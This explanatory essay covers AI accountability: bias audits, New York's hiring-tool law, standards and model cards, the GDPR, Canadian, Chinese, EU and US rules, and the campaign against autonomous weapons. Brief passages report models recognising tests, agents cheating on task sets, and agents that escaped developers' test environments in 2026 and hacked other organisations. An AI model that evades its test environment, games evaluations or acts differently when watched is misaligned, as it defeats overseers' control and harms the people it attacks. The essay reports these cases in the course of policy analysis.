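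The companies had a commercial incentive to repair the fault. They sold similar products to the same kind of customer, so a buyer who read the study could switch to a more accurate rival, and each company knew that its rivals had seen the same scores. They could also repair the fault without giving up the product.

Part of the improvement may be specific to this test. The researchers had not released their photographs between the two audits, but a company could have collected a similar set from parliamentary websites. In 2019 NIST tested 189 programs on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

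A company can also make its product look better by changing how it scores the test. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM counted only the answers in which the program was at least 99% confident.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City made audits compulsory for one kind of software. Under a law of 2021, which took effect in July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. They must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates

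impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies have generally treated anything below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing the figure.

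For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether this is the case. Two employers can therefore use the same program while only one has to audit it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, an effect of the law that the students could not have seen on a website.

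An employer with a bad audit has good reason to hide it. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and such a case can cost much more than the city's fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or about $550,000 a year. The city also relied on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they have never heard of. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Either withheld audits or fair software would produce that pattern, but people in the audit business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8.

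The published ratios can also be wrong. Gerchick and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Many of the audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex. Suppose another 50 people had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and 10 of them had advanced. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 50/150 and their ratio 0.67. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

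In December 2025, state auditors called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 in the same set. When the state auditors phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. The city has since agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

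Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to test and published the results whether or not the companies liked them. In New York, by contrast, the employer decides whether the law applies, hires the auditor and posts the report. A law could keep audits compulsory but remove much of the employer's discretion by having auditors file every report with the regulator.

### Certificates, drafts and model cards in 2026

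The main AI standard that companies can be certified against is ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 finished in December 2023. It requires an AI policy, clear responsibilities, assessments of risk and of effects on people, internal audits and regular reviews by management. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have obtained certificates covering at least some of their AI services. A certificate covers how a company manages AI and includes no test results for its models, so it doesn't prove that a model is safe. For example, Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and the following year its models broke into real systems during tests.

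The EU is writing separate standards to support the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't fully serve that purpose, since it helps an organisation manage AI in pursuit of its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights from particular products. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the new standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they agreed to skip a final vote on some drafts to finish by the end of 2026. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies still had no standards to follow.

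IEEE also has a project on guardrails, P3395, which covers safeguards, controls and preventive techniques for AI models. Its volunteers first met in November 2023, three days after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. *AI Horizon Scanning* (2024), a white paper by members of the group, surveys subjects for the standard and states that it is not itself a standard. It gives much attention to failures that spread from one automated system to another. Its main example is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled millions of computers in July 2024, an accident that did not involve AI. This example is reasonable for a group concerned with infrastructure, but it also shows how much work the group still had to do a year after its first meeting.

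Developers publish far more model cards than they did in 2018, but the safety sections often contain little detail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% described the model's architecture, and about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. For open-weight models, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that safety sections often consist of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no information on how the model was tested or when its safeguards fail. The amount of safety information in a card depends more on who developed the model than on how many people use it. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as showing that developers report few results on responsible-AI benchmarks compared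 with capability benchmarks.

Safety results are missing partly because of the template itself. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the 2018 template has a section on ethics but no dedicated place for safety tests. This omission mattered little for a model that detects smiles, but a developer can also complete every section for a model that helps people hack computers without reporting how much it helps them.

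### Whether measurement is ready

Many people think it is too early to standardise tests of advanced models. Einarsson and colleagues, reporting on a January 2023 workshop, contrast AI with aviation, where everyone can tell whether a plane arrived with its passengers unhurt. An AI system might count as safe if it harms nobody, if it does more good than harm, or if it does less harm than whatever it replaced, and these definitions can give different answers for the same system. Some models now recognise tests, and agents' cheating rates vary so much between sets of tasks that nobody knows which rate a standard should limit. Setting standards is also slow. A three-year project that began in late 2023 would have started with GPT-4 and finished after several companies' models had escaped their test environments.

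Einarsson and colleagues still want researchers to develop audits early. Given the difficulty of defining safety, they propose to identify particular harms, work out which kinds of system tend to cause them, and measure those. Gender Shades supports this approach, since it measured one error on one task without a general definition of safety, and companies corrected much of that error within months. The approach is less useful against harms that nobody has yet seen, and Einarsson and colleagues accept that no list of past incidents can fully prevent them.

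The objection is strongest against a fixed pass mark, because companies will aim for it even if it measures the wrong thing. It is much weaker against a reporting standard, because experts don't have to agree on a safe score before they require developers to state how many attempts the testers made, whether the filters were on, which results they left out, and how often the model appeared to recognise the test.

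## Laws and government rules

A legislature can make a reporting standard compulsory, so that a developer that leaves out embarrassing test results breaks the law. Officials can also demand documents, test a product and order its withdrawal without the company's consent, which an auditor hired by the company cannot do. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority used a data law that predated ChatGPT to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data through the chatbot. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a form for people to object to the use of their data in training.

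Fines go to the state, but courts can also make a company compensate the person it harmed. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded him about C$650. Claims against a model's developer are usually harder, because the victim has to show what the developer did wrong and the developer holds the evidence. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive lets people claim for damage caused by defective software, including AI, without proving negligence.

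### The regulator's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described the main difficulty for regulators in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol, which oil companies and carmakers had designed refineries and engines around. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem, and advised choosing technologies that people can still correct later. By that test, keeping a model on a company's server is safer than publishing its weights.

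People who favour precaution would act early. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference, states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Some supporters add that anyone who wants to introduce a technology should have to show that it is safe. Matthew Scherer's 2016 plan for a certifying agency was milder, because it would have let companies sell AI without a certificate. If an uncertified system hurt someone, its makers and sellers would have had to pay damages even if they had been careful. If the system was certified, the victim would have had to prove negligence.

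Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends the opposite approach, which he calls "permissionless innovation". He would let people try new technologies by default, unless there is a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and deal with problems as they appear. He argues that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents a society from ever reaching the best outcomes. In 2016 the White House reported a consensus among those who sent it comments that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time".

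Waiting to regulate is sensible when harms are small, visible and reversible, as Moffatt's was. It is a bad policy for harms that happen all at once, because nobody can correct the mistake afterward, and for harms that victims can't detect, such as a biased program rejecting their job applications. But early rules can also cause harm that is hard to see, such as when patients go without a helpful medical program because it reaches hospitals two years late. They can also target the wrong thing, as the EU found with general-purpose models.

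### Automated decisions in Europe and Canada

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. One example is the refusal of a loan. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

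The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an employer could pay a clerk to approve whatever the computer recommends. New York's hiring law has a similar weakness. European courts have narrowed the loophole. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human review was little more than symbolic when Uber dismissed some drivers for suspected fraud. That December the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which lenders rely heavily. Otherwise the agency could have said that it only calculated the score, and the bank could have said that a person made the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rule, so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

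Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since April 2019, applies to federal departments. Before using a program to make or support decisions about people, officials answer a questionnaire that produces a risk score, given as a percentage of the possible points.

| Level | Score | Expected effects of a decision | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | up to 25% | Reversible and brief | The program may |
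| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | The program may |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and continuing | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and permanent | A person |

Higher levels also require more explanation, outside review and senior approval. Suppose a program rules on claims for a disability benefit and scores 56%, because it uses health data and affects poor people's incomes. It is at Level III, so a person has to make each final decision. But the questionnaire also awards points for safeguards, such as tests for bias and a way to appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may take 15% off its risk score:

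56% × 0.85 = 47.6%.

The program drops to Level II and is now allowed to refuse claims by itself. The safeguards may well make errors less likely, but an error would harm the claimant as much as before.

Officials fill in the questionnaire about their own projects. They must publish the results, so journalists and opposition politicians can examine them, but the directive imposes no fines. It is still in force, and since 2023 it has also covered departments' internal systems, such as those for hiring. A bill to regulate private companies, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act of 2022, lapsed when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025.

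### Facial recognition in San Francisco

In May 2019, San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Supporters feared that the police would use it to track people through the streets and would misidentify some of them. The ban did not cover shops, private citizens or federal officers at the airport. Within months the supervisors had to amend it because city employees' iPhones used facial recognition to unlock.

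A flat ban on police use of facial recognition is much simpler to apply than a scoring system, but police can still ask another agency to run the search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had done this at least five times since the city's ban. None of the searches produced a match, and the city did not penalize the department. Boston, Portland and other cities also passed bans. New Orleans banned police use in 2020 and partly reversed the ban in 2022, when officials were worried about rising crime.

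### China's rules on algorithms

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, about six months after the first draft. These algorithms choose which videos, news or products a user sees. Companies have to let users switch off personalized recommendations. They may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices, and delivery platforms have to protect the pay and rest time of workers who are assigned orders by an algorithm. A company whose algorithm can influence public opinion has to register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In August 2022 the regulator published a list of 30 registered algorithms, including some from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

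Chinese officials then adopted rules on synthetic media in November 2022, which took effect in January 2023. Providers must label generated content that might mislead the public, verify users' identities, and tell users who edit another person's face or voice to get that person's consent. In 2023 the government extended registration and security assessments to public chatbots, and in September 2025 it added more detailed labelling rules.

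Because each rule covered one kind of product, the government could write it quickly and then adapt it for the next. It also had no strong opposition or independent courts to slow it down. Under the same rules that protect delivery riders, companies must also promote "positive energy", the Communist Party's phrase for uplifting content it approves of, and a register of algorithms is as useful for censorship as for safety inspection.

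### The AI Act as proposed in 2021

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a single law for nearly all uses of AI, excluding systems developed or used only for military purposes. The Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021) sorts these uses into four tiers of risk.

| Tier | Examples | What the proposal required |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by governments; talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things | A ban |
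| High | Software that sorts CVs, marks exams or rates borrowers; robot-assisted surgery | Risk management, good data, records, human oversight and an assessment before sale |
| Limited | Chatbots | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | Nothing new, though companies could adopt voluntary codes |

Police were banned in principle from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing children, prevent an imminent attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority had to approve each use, but in urgent cases it could do so afterwards. San Francisco's ban had no comparable exceptions.

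The draft law published with the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* would classify a commercial program that ranks job applications using machine learning as high-risk. The program counts as AI because it uses machine learning to produce recommendations. It doesn't manipulate or exploit people in any of the forbidden ways, and it isn't a safety part of a machine or toy. But an annex lists eight areas of high-risk use, and the entry on employment includes "screening or filtering applications". The classification doesn't depend on how simple the program is or how many people apply.

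The seller would have to identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It would also have to keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and tell employers how accurate the program is and for whom it works less well. A person would have to be able to override or stop it. The seller would then check its own compliance, register the program in an EU database and put a CE mark on it, as manufacturers do with toys. Self-assessment was the rule for seven of the eight areas. In the eighth, biometric identification, a company needed an outside assessment unless it followed official standards.

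The draft's penalties were much larger than New York's. A seller with €1 billion in yearly worldwide turnover could pay up to €40 million (4%) for failing to keep logs and up to €60 million (6%) for bad training data, the same limit as for a banned practice. The draft required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a standard that no real collection of job applications meets. Legislators later added the words "to the best extent possible".

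### What the proposal missed

The 2021 draft classified a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and documentation. A language model has no single intended purpose. When the draft was published, OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for ten months, and a customer could use it to rank applicants or write contracts or poems.

The draft therefore put little obligation on OpenAI. If a small firm built a CV sorter on GPT-3, that firm became the provider and had to document how the system had been trained and on what data, even though it had never seen the data and had no right to demand it. Although the Commission knew that firms built on other companies' models, since the draft required them to document how they had used or altered "pre-trained systems" from third parties, it left the duties with the firm that built the final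 product.

The Commission also planned to keep the Act current by updating the list of high-risk systems without a new law. But it could add systems only within the eight existing areas, all defined by use, so it could not have added general-purpose models.

In November 2021, a redraft of the EU's AI Act circulated among the member states. It specified that selling a general-purpose model did not by itself bring the model under the law. A year later, the states' ministers agreed instead to extend some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems. They voted six days after the release of ChatGPT, but diplomats had prepared the text before the release. The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Their developers must give technical information to companies that build on the models and publish a summary of the training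 data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Thierer could cite this as a case of officials regulating before they understood the technology. But the mistake did little damage because the EU takes years to pass a law, so legislators could still change the draft rather than having to amend a law already in force.

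### The AI Act in late 2026

The slow procedure has caused more trouble for the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission proposed delaying them by more than a year, partly because the technical standards were late. Parliament approved the delay on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July as the date the amending law took effect, six days before the old deadline.

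| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; most rules on labelling |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent; machine-readable marks on the output of older systems |
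| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV sorters |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products, such as lifts |

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, says the new dates give companies legal certainty. The dates also mean that the CV sorter's seller won't have to meet the requirements until more than six and a half years after the program was put on the high-risk list. Employers are adopting such programs in the meantime, which is the entrenchment that Collingridge described. The 2021 draft exempted high-risk systems already on the market until someone significantly changed their design or purpose. The final Act kept a version of this exemption, so a later start probably exempts more systems.

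By contrast, legislators gave companies only months to comply with the ban on sexual images, which they added to the same amending law after a scandal over images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The ban didn't have to wait for a technical standard because the images were already known to be harmful.

Even the limited tier's labelling rules are hard to apply. A company doesn't have to tell users that they are talking to AI if this is "obvious", and the rules for deepfakes are looser for evident satire. Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab, which studies disinformation, points out that satire stops being obvious once somebody reposts it elsewhere (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Researchers also told Soares that AI messages can persuade people who know that AI produced them.

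### The Commission's powers and its first cases

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, examine the models, require safeguards, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that refusing a request for information is itself punishable, and that the powers apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its AI Office talks with developers about their methods, and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

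Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them show compliance. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Meta has not signed, so it must find another way to prove that it complies with the law.

The AI Office has few staff for this work. In July 2026 it had 145, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models, and to act early because the first three to six months will "set the tone for years". The office would be acting under pressure from the US government.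 When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

The first big test concerns agents that escaped OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments and hacked other organisations in summer 2026. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

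Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that they meant to test in closed environments, and that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. Stanciuc says the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's case would be easier to make if the companies were already selling the models involved, or close versions of them. If the companies win, the Act will leave a large gap, because a model can now do serious damage before it goes on the market.

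### The United States

In April 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, two Democratic senators and a Democratic representative introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in Congress. The bill would have required companies that had more than $50 million in yearly revenue or held data on more than a million people to assess their high-risk automated systems for bias, privacy and security, and to correct the problems they found. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would have enforced it. Sponsors introduced revised versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but no version became law.

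In October 2022 the Biden White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It names five protections: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. The last resembles the European right to human intervention, but people cannot enforce it in court. The document's legal notice says it is non-binding and "does not constitute U.S. government policy". In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that directed federal agencies to act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which he could not have done with a statute.

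Congress has been stuck since then, mostly over whether a national law should override state laws. AI companies complain about having to follow as many as fifty sets of rules. Opponents of an override fear that Congress would cancel the state laws and put little in their place. In 2025 House Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. That December Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and tie some funding to compliance, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The new White House accord is voluntary. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them.

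States have filled part of the gap. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. A developer that breaks its own framework can now be fined up to $1 million per violation; before, it would mostly have faced criticism. But the developer still writes the framework and may revise it if it publishes its reasons, and $1 million is a small sum for these companies. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. New York's governor signed a law similar to California's in December 2025. Colorado legislators passed a broader law on high-risk decisions in 2024, then postponed it before it took effect.

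Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

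A ban on superintelligence alone may take effect too late, if such a system would be hard to switch off. To act sooner, legislators have to name precursor traits, but any trait that appears early enough to be a useful warning may already be present in products that people use every day. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That would at least forbid an activity rather than a level of ability, but legislators would have to distinguish it from the ordinary programming that AI already does for its developers.

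### Limits on the government's own power

Officials who can order a company to withdraw a model can also use that power to punish a company they dislike. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the US government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that this endangers constitutionally protected speech. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank wary of most regulation, but two events in 2026 support his argument. The June export controls cut off every customer's access to Anthropic's newest models for more than two weeks. Earlier that year, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued.

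This is more a reason to write the powers into law than to withhold them. The 2021 draft of the AI Act capped fines and required officials to consider how serious an offence was, how long it lasted and whether other authorities had already fined the company for it. Companies can also challenge the Commission's decisions in court. American officials who rely on export or procurement law are using tools designed for other purposes, and a company may not learn what it did wrong until its customers have lost access. An emergency can justify acting before a hearing. The AI Act draft let police begin urgent searches without approval, but they still had to seek it during the search or afterwards.

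## The campaign to limit autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act, which regulates software that ranks job applicants, does not cover software that picks targets for an army. Campaigners have sought a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013, which makes theirs the longest-running organised call for an international legal limit on AI. There is still no treaty, and in November 2026 governments agreed only to spend two more years on a text that may or may not be binding.

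### One missile in two categories

In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The US definition is similar and includes weapons that a supervising operator could stop. Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much narrower definition in 2011, which, according to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, covered only systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". A government with that definition could support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up any weapons it owns.

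Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Governments have not agreed on a definition. Roughly, it means that a person should know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the attack, should decide to make it, and should be accountable for the result. An officer who approves a computer's suggestions after looking at each for two seconds takes part in the decision but has little control over it.

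Under US rules, a missile that starts looking for tanks only after launch can count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how its crew uses it. If the crew has spotted a particular column of tanks and times the shot so that probably nothing else will be in the missile's view, the missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. If the crew fires the same missile into a valley where enemy tanks are likely to be, it is autonomous because the missile selects the target. If the column drives off during the flight and other vehicles arrive, the first case becomes much like the second without anyone having decided that it should. A treaty that banned a list of devices would therefore miss much of the problem unless it also limited how armies use them.

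### The Pentagon's review

The US definition comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The think tank CSIS points out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the 2012 directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Both versions require designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

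The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out two reviews. Before formal development of, for example, a drone that hunts for enemy rocket launchers, three senior officials must verify that it is designed to attack only within the area and time its commander intends, and to break off or ask an operator for input if it can't. They also check how the design deals with risks to bystanders, whether there are plans to test it against an enemy who tries to fool it, and whether lawyers have done a first review. Before troops use the drone, senior officials review the test results and the operators' training. They must also confirm that operators can switch it off and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

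Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, as are many others, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship by shooting at incoming missiles. The exemption for these defensive systems is sensible, since a sailor can't approve every shot when a dozen missiles arrive at once, and the targets are not people. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons at all. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need", when commanders are most likely to want an untested weapon.

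Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive defines "appropriate levels". Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, said in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) that the directive sets out a process but doesn't settle whether a soldier must make the final decision or only supervise. Human Rights Watch also cites a 2019 congressional report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review had ever stopped a weapon. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense (2023) that he thought the clearer 2023 procedure was meant partly to give project managers "a green light".

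The directive may soon change again, because a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials are already working to deadlines for it.

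### The campaign, the letter and the eleven principles

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. They wanted autonomous weapons banned before armies came to depend on them. The precedent was lasers designed to blind people, which governments banned in 1995, before any army had adopted them, by adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty.

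In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter through the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Thousands of researchers signed, including Demis Hassabis and Stuart Russell. They expected such weapons to be feasible within years, not decades, and noted that most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons. The letter largely confirmed Selman's guess that his field might agree on such a ban. But few of the signatories were weapons developers, and the governments that bought weapons had not signed.

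The CCW's members began informal talks in May 2014 and set up a formal expert group, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Several restate existing law: the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, states should check that new weapons are legal, and people remain responsible because accountability can't pass to a machine. Others deal with hacking, theft by terrorists and the habit of describing weapons as if they were human. The eleventh, which the group added that year, concerns how people and machines should interact, but doesn't specify what kind of interaction or how much. None of the principles bans a weapon. The Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) describes the result of nearly ten years of discussion as a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limits.

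### What a ban would prevent

Much of the case for a ban concerns who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills civilians. The commander can say he never chose them as a target, and the programmer can say she could not have foreseen the situation. War crimes usually require intent or at least recklessness, so a court may be unable to convict anyone. Opponents of a ban reply that commanders are responsible for the weapons they launch and states for what their forces do. This is a good argument that victims can be compensated, and Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake on similar reasoning. It is a weaker argument that someone can be punished, especially if the commander followed an approved procedure. However, a treaty could partly solve that problem without banning the weapons, by specifying which officer is responsible.

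The argument from dignity applies even if autonomous weapons make no mistakes. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) objects that weapons which target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". A sceptic can answer that firing an artillery shell at a map coordinate shows the victims no more respect, but a person chose that coordinate. The ICRC wants to ban only autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't predict, which is narrower and more defensible than banning all autonomous weapons. But if a machine really did kill fewer bystanders than soldiers do, refusing to use it under even this narrower ban would lead to more deaths.

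Wiener had worried about a war machine too fast for people to stop. If opposing armies each have one, the machines will react to each other, and neither army will have been able to test how they interact. An army can limit its own weapons, for example by requiring a person's approval before they strike across a border. But it will be tempted to drop that rule if it expects the enemy to respond in milliseconds, so a limit that both sides accept is more likely to last.

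The 2015 letter put most emphasis on the cheap mass use of autonomous weapons. Its signatories predicted that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they need no rare or expensive materials. Ten thousand autonomous drones could need only a few people willing to give the order, while piloted ones would require many pilots, some of whom may refuse to massacre civilians. Critics answer, correctly in the case of small groups, that terrorists don't sign treaties and can buy the parts in shops. But a treaty could still keep arms manufacturers from mass-producing and exporting finished weapons, and a militia would find it much harder to build ten thousand reliable drones than to buy them.

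### What opponents say against it

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has long argued that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or exhaustion. A robot can hold its fire until someone shoots at it. He may be right, but a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths. An army that makes 1,000 attacks and wrongly hits civilians in 2% of them makes 20 mistakes. If machines halve that rate but make attacks so cheap that the army carries out 10,000, it makes 100 mistakes. Copies of one program also share its faults, while soldiers tend to make different mistakes. Arkin's argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a ban that lasts until somebody has good measurements from realistic conditions.

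Verification is probably the hardest problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may differ from one that doesn't by only a few lines of software, which an army can change after the inspectors leave. Supporters of a treaty reply that countries have mostly obeyed the ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors. But blinding lasers were never very useful, so countries gave up little by banning them. A drone that can finish its attack alone keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, which is a large advantage in a war like the one in Ukraine. Limits on a weapon's range, explosive charge or time in the air would be easier to check than limits on its software, but they would cover less of what campaigners want.

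Russia contends that existing law is enough. The laws of war already require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. The UN and ICRC's *Joint call by the UN Secretary-General* responds that states can disagree about how these general rules apply to autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's practice gives this response some support, since its officials thought these weapons needed special reviews in addition to the general law. This doesn't show that the extra rules have to be international, but an army that restrains itself alone has no assurance that its enemies will do the same.

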